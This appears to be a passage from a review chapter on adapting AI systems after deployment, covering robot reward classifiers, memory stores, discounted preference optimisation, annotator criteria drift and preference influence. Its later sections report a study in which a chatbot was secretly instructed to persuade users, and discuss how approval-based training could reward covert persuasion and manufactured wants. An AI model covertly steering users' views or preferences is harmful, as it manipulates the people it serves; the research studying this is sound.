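In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and putting away a box of medicine. A person watched, took over when necessary and confirmed successes. The robot earned a reward for completing the task, and a classifier could also give this reward when it recognised success in the camera images. Developers usually train such a classifier in advance and don't update it afterwards. If the lighting changes, the classifier may no longer recognise that a connector is plugged in.

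EvoHIL keeps training the classifier while the robot works. An image becomes an example of success only if the person confirmed it. Every other image counts as a tentative example of failure, even if the classifier was confident enough to give the reward. This keeps the classifier's mistakes from becoming positive training examples. However, if the person forgets to confirm a success, the classifier is trained on it as a failure. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias because a false success ends the attempt early and teaches the policy the wrong behavior.

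Two further safeguards limit sudden changes. A new version of the classifier must score at least 92% on examples kept out of its training. Each parameter then moves only a tenth of the way from its current value to the new one. If the new version stayed the same, the parameters would need seven such updates to move more than halfway to it.

In the candy-pushing task, the scene changed twice during 40,000 steps. The updated classifier's agreement with the person's confirmations fell after each change but recovered, ending at about 96%. A fixed classifier's agreement fell to about 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the medicine-box task, the updated classifier dropped to about 65% after a change and finished at 91%, compared with 40% for the fixed one.

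These figures come from one run per task, and the test images came from the same pool as the training images, so the figures probably overstate how well the updated classifier works. The robots' success rates are better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system pushed the candy correctly in 93% of trials and stowed the box in 73%. Without the updated classifier, the rates were 70% and 47%.

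The policy also has to work in the new lighting without getting worse in the old. Instead of collecting new data, EvoHIL uses software to relight the recorded images and keeps the recorded actions and rewards. Training then mixes original and relit recordings and adds a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the earlier policy and its value estimates. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on USB insertion with a simpler kind of policy. Before this stage, the best version of that policy succeeded every time in the original light and half the time in the new light.

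| Recordings replayed | Penalty for moving away | Original light | New light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relit only | No | 33% | 57% |
| Relit only | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| 75% original, 25% relit | No | 77% | 67% |
| 75% original, 25% relit | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Training on relit recordings alone gained seven points under the new lighting but lost two thirds of the successes under the old. Each row reports one selected policy from one training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is clear enough to support replaying old data. The method only works if the setting has changed and the goal has not. Relit recordings can keep their old rewards because lighting doesn't affect whether the connector went in. If the robot's owner had wanted the connector in a different port, the old rewards would train the robot to use the wrong one.

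### Adapting without changing the parameters

A system can also adapt by adding to its memory while its parameters stay fixed. In *Dejavu*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) start with a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They train a smaller network to correct each movement, then freeze both networks. After that, the system changes only by adding to a store of past runs.

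At each step, the system searches stored runs with similar instructions for a moment that resembles the current camera view, with some preference for shorter runs. The small network compares that moment with the present one and adjusts the policy's movement so that the next view will look more like what followed in the stored run. The system stores a new run only if the robot completes the task.

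| Method, on four real-robot tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 25.8% |
| Copying the movement from the most similar stored step | 18.2% |
| Learned corrections without a store | 31.2% |
| Dejavu, up to 300 stored steps per task | 50.8% |
| Dejavu, up to 1,000 stored steps per task | 70.2% |

Copying a memory did worse than using none, so the benefit depends on adapting the memory to the present scene. The gain from a larger store suggests that the memories matter, not just the small network's training. The direct test of learning after deployment would be to follow one robot as it gradually improves, but the table only compares stores of different sizes.

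A store has a practical advantage over retraining because a team can delete a bad memory, whereas OpenAI had no comparable way to remove goblins from a trained model's parameters. But stored successes can go out of date. If the owner starts keeping bottles on a different shelf, every stored success will show the wrong shelf. Replacing the oldest runs would help, although Wu and colleagues suggest it only to save space.

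Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, make a more general case for correcting a model while it runs. What counts as acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training set can list every combination. They describe retraining as the slowest of several feedback loops, and propose faster ones that measure what a model is doing as it generates an answer and steer it. Someone still has to choose what such a controller measures and its target value. If people's preferences change, those choices go out of date just as a reward model does.

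In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose handling preferences that differ between people or shift over time by training a range of policies in advance, each with a different balance between goals. The system would start with a default policy and switch to a neighbouring one when a user's expression or tone of voice suggests dissatisfaction. It could also remember each person's preferred policy. None of this requires further training, and a mistaken switch is easy to undo.

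The proposal includes no experiments, and its weak point is interpreting users' reactions. A user may frown at the answer itself, at the news it contains or at a noise outside. Harland and colleagues also note that users adapt to the system while it adapts to them, so each correction suits the previous interaction rather than the current one.

### Counting old judgements for less

When people have changed their minds, more data reflecting their old preferences makes the results worse. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping every past judgement worked best, but their simulated labeller's preferences never changed. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) also keep every judgement, but give older ones less weight.

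They start from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For a comparison in which someone chose answer a over answer b, it uses the gap

h = β × [log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b))]

The symbols π, π_ref and β mean the same as in the formula for the KL penalty. The gap is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. It plays the part of the difference between two reward-model scores, so the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a predicted probability that people choose a, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−h)). Ordinary DPO makes the choices in the data as probable as possible and treats all of them equally. The discounted version minimises

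loss = −sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × log(1 / (1 + exp(−h)))

where T is the current period, t is the period in which the person made the judgement, and the discount γ is between 0 and 1. For the newest judgements, t is T − 1, so the exponent is zero and they count fully.

| Age compared with the newest judgements | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 1 | 1 |
| 2 periods | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 10 periods | 0.60 | 0.028 |
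| 50 periods | 0.077 | 0.00000002 |

With a discount of 0.95 per period, a judgement ten periods old still has 60% of the weight of a new one. With a discount of 0.7, it has less than 3%, so it would take about 35 such judgements to match the weight of one new one.

A lower discount lets the policy react faster, but the policy then rests on fewer judgements. Suppose 60% of people prefer long answers, and then overnight 60% prefer short ones. A team collects five judgements per period and estimates the majority's preference from a discounted average of the judgements.

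| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Periods until the average favours short answers | 14 | 2 |
| Chance, long after the change, that noise makes the average favour long answers in a given period | About 0.2% | About 14% |

With γ = 0.7, the team would catch the change almost at once, but later it would see false reversals in about one period out of seven. More judgements per period reduce the noise without slowing the reaction. A team that can't collect more has to decide whether reacting late or reacting to noise is worse. For the price of a product or the name of a minister, two weeks of stale answers may be worse than some noise. For tone, a policy that keeps changing may annoy people more than one that lags behind.

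The discount also applies to every topic at the same rate, although preferences on some topics hardly change. A judgement made 50 periods ago about a rare and dangerous request keeps 8% of its influence with a discount factor of 0.95 and effectively none with 0.7, and there may be no recent example to replace it. It would be safer to discount only judgements on topics where repeated questions show that people have changed their minds.

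### The guarantee, and how to choose the discount

Son and colleagues prove a limit on *regret*, the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best policy for people's present preferences. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of judgements and d is the number of features that describe an answer. B is the *variation budget*, an upper limit on how far the parameters that represent people's preferences move in total. Four times as much drift doubles the limit. Halving it takes 16 times as many judgements, compared with four times under the usual guarantees for preferences that stay fixed.

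The proof covers only *log-linear* policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant. It also assumes that every period supplies some judgements and that the reference model produces a sufficient variety of answers. It places no restriction on timing, so the drift may come gradually or all at once. The discount that achieves the guarantee is

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

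With 8 features and 100 periods, the formula gives a discount of 0.95 for a budget of 2 and 0.7 for a budget of 72. In a simulation of this size, Son and colleagues moved the preferences gradually from one set of features to another, a total distance of about 3.1. The formula gives 0.94 for that distance, and preferences would have to make the same change about 23 times within the 100 periods to justify 0.7. The formula therefore favours mild discounts unless preferences are extremely volatile. However, a team must know the budget B in advance and cannot determine it directly from a set of judgements.

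The choice of discount mattered little in the simulation. Any discount from 0.5 to 0.97 gave accuracy above 80%, though low values made training slower. Above 0.97, the results began to resemble those of ordinary DPO. Discarding all judgements older than a fixed age could work about as well, but the results depended more on the age chosen.

Son and colleagues then trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on preferences that shifted over 100 periods. In one test, the preferences moved from survey answers typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt did not help ordinary DPO much. In other tests, one reward model replaced another as the source of the judgements. When the switch came late and reversed most of the choices,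 the discounted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points. When preferences did not change, the two methods performed equally well, so a mild discount is a low-risk way to guard against drift.

The tests are more favourable to discounting than real use would be. In one set, Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the date of the switch, which a team would not know in practice. All the drift was also artificial. Switching between two reward models reverses thousands of choices on a single day, whereas real people change their minds at different times and on different subjects. The experiments show that discounting works when preferences have drifted, but they don't measure how much preferences drift in real use.

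### Learning what to look for by judging

Annotators' standards can also change within an afternoon. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs. The developer describes criteria, such as a length limit or a particular tone, in ordinary language, and a language model turns each criterion into several candidate tests. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best agree with those grades.

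Nine practitioners who use language models at work tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some participants graded outputs before writing any criteria, but they still refined their criteria as they went on and changed earlier grades. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

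A study of nine people on one task can't show how common this is, but it casts doubt on the assumption, normally made in reward-model training, that all the judgements apply the same criteria. Anthropic and Meta both trained reward models on judgements that people had made at different stages of experience. If an annotator only notices at the thirtieth summary that the model invents deadlines, they probably rewarded invented deadlines in some of the first 29.

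Discounting by age would reduce the influence of those grades, but also of the annotator's sound early judgements. Asking the annotator to regrade the first few outputs at the end of the session corrects the mistakes directly and shows how common they are. If 6 of the first 20 grades change, compared with 1 of 20 from late in the session, the early grades need to be reviewed.

However, not every change in criteria is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes became less common in people's criteria once they had started reviewing outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular examples, and reports a similar pattern when language models write the criteria. Randomly assigning people to two groups could help answer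 this. Each group would start with a different batch of outputs, and then both would grade the same large batch. If their criteria converge, they have probably learned something about the task; if not, each group is still reacting to the outputs it saw first.

Researchers had encountered a related problem years earlier with simpler learners. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. After each step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (highest praise). In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an adequate dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the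 detour.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the third |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Adequate | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but workers praised it in a dog that had been bad and punished it in the others. Their feedback depended on the policy they thought they were training. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people roughly report an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

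advantage = value of the action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

If people judge an answer against what they are used to, an answer worth 6 would get +2 from someone used to answers worth 4 and −2 from someone used to answers worth 8. The results support this only in part. An adequate dog that repeats its usual detour is no better or worse than before, so its advantage is zero and it should get neutral feedback, yet the workers in this group gave the harshest feedback on average. The difference between the adequate and good groups was not statistically significant. Workers may have lost patience with a dog that hadn't improved.

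If feedback measures improvement, a policy that treats it as a fixed reward may abandon good habits. Trainers praise a habit less as the learner masters it, and the policy treats the fading praise as a falling reward. MacGlashan and colleagues instead use the feedback directly as the size and direction of the next update, so the policy does not change when the trainer gives no feedback. They prove that this method, called COACH, converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage, and they used it to teach a small robot five behaviours.

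Annotators who compare two answers from the same chatbot largely avoid the problem, because they judge both answers by the same expectations. But users who vote on single answers may come to expect more as the chatbot improves, and give a thumbs-down to an answer that would have delighted them a year before. Pooling such votes across versions would then make the old version look better than it was. Following MacGlashan and colleagues, a team can check for this by showing one fixed answer to people with different recent experience of the chatbot.

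### Whose preferences count if the system changes them?

If a system changes what people want, they will later approve of what it did. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) explains that Carroll and colleagues treat a person's preferences as part of the world that the system acts on, so an action can change both what happens and how the person will later judge it. The designer then has to decide which of the person's successive preferences count. Performative prediction involves a similar loop, but the measure of success stays fixed while the data change.

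In an invented example, a video app can either leave someone's evenings as they are or encourage more viewing. The table shows how each choice scores by the person's starting preferences and by the preferences they would have after a year of encouragement.

| App's choice | By the person's original preferences | By their later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave evenings alone | 6 | 3 |
| Encourage viewing | 2 | 8 |

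The original preferences favour leaving the person alone, and the later ones favour encouragement. Encouragement has the higher total across the two columns, 10 to 9, but only because the app has made the new preference so strong. A system that maximises the total therefore has an incentive to create intense wants that it can easily satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had early on, RLHF favours the judgements they make after an interaction, and recommender systems favour what people want in the moment. Son and colleagues use the same scheme to classify their discounted method as one that prioritises present preferences. This is reasonable unless the app itself caused the change in preferences, in which case a low discount factor makes the objective follow the app's influence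 sooner.

One cautious rule is to allow a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. The app's policy of encouraging viewing fails because it scores 2 by the original preferences, while inaction scores 6. Piano lessons also fail the rule if the pupil hates practising at first, even if the pupil is later glad of them. Inaction always passes, so the rule may often recommend doing nothing. No simple rule can block the app and permit the lessons without a judgement about which changes are good for people.

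### How much can a chatbot move people?

The size of this problem depends on how easily systems change people's views in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these two also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

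Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, though the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, 40% of the covert group never encountered an argument. But the effect was weak even among people who did, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. A passing remark of about 54 words is apparently much less persuasive than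 a conversation devoted to the subject.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, about 0.12 standard deviations, but they would lower the chatbot's score in a system trained on user approval.

The experiment is reassuring about secret instructions on a political topic, but less so about training. Its chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction, whereas training on approval can try many approaches and keep those that raise the reward. When Velez and colleagues scored alternative replies with an open-source reward model, the covert ones scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones, so training on such a reward would discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion. People would also be exposed to a chatbot's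 style more often than to its views on basic income, because every answer has a tone and a length but few conversations touch on that topic. A chatbot could therefore accustom people to its own style in every conversation. The study did not measure preferences about style.

The study's design would suit them, though. Both versions of the chatbot ran during the same weeks, so news and fashion affected all the groups alike, and any difference between the groups must come from the chatbot. A company could similarly keep a random group of users on an older model and ask both groups to judge the same answers. It would need a large group, because Velez and colleagues had final answers from 2,566 people and could only just detect the covert effect. With a tenth as many people, the margin of error would be about three times as wide, and the company could not detect even an effect several times as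 large as the covert one.

### Are there preferences to protect?

Kanwal and Tran draw on psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences through choosing, using tools and dealing with others, rather than having settled preferences that a system either respects or disturbs. Even asking people a question affects their preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when a description gives its survival rate than when it gives the equivalent death rate. Schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want, and few would call all of that manipulation. On this view, influence is "neither bad nor avoidable", and designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it.

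Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change someone. For example, it should not set a person's immediate wants against their long-term commitments, and the person should endorse the result when looking back. The piano teacher would pass the second test, which is an advantage over the cautious rule. The video app might pass it too, because the person looking back has the preferences that the app produced. They therefore combine endorsement with limits on manipulation. Their framework is a sketch, and many of its quantities, such as how much someone's wants and values conflict, have no agreed measure.

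Their argument does weaken any test that relies on recovering what people wanted before the system arrived, since earlier tools and questions also shaped those preferences. A randomised comparison avoids this problem because it needs no neutral starting point. It measures how people's preferences differ after they use one of two versions of a system, and people can then discuss which differences they are willing to accept.
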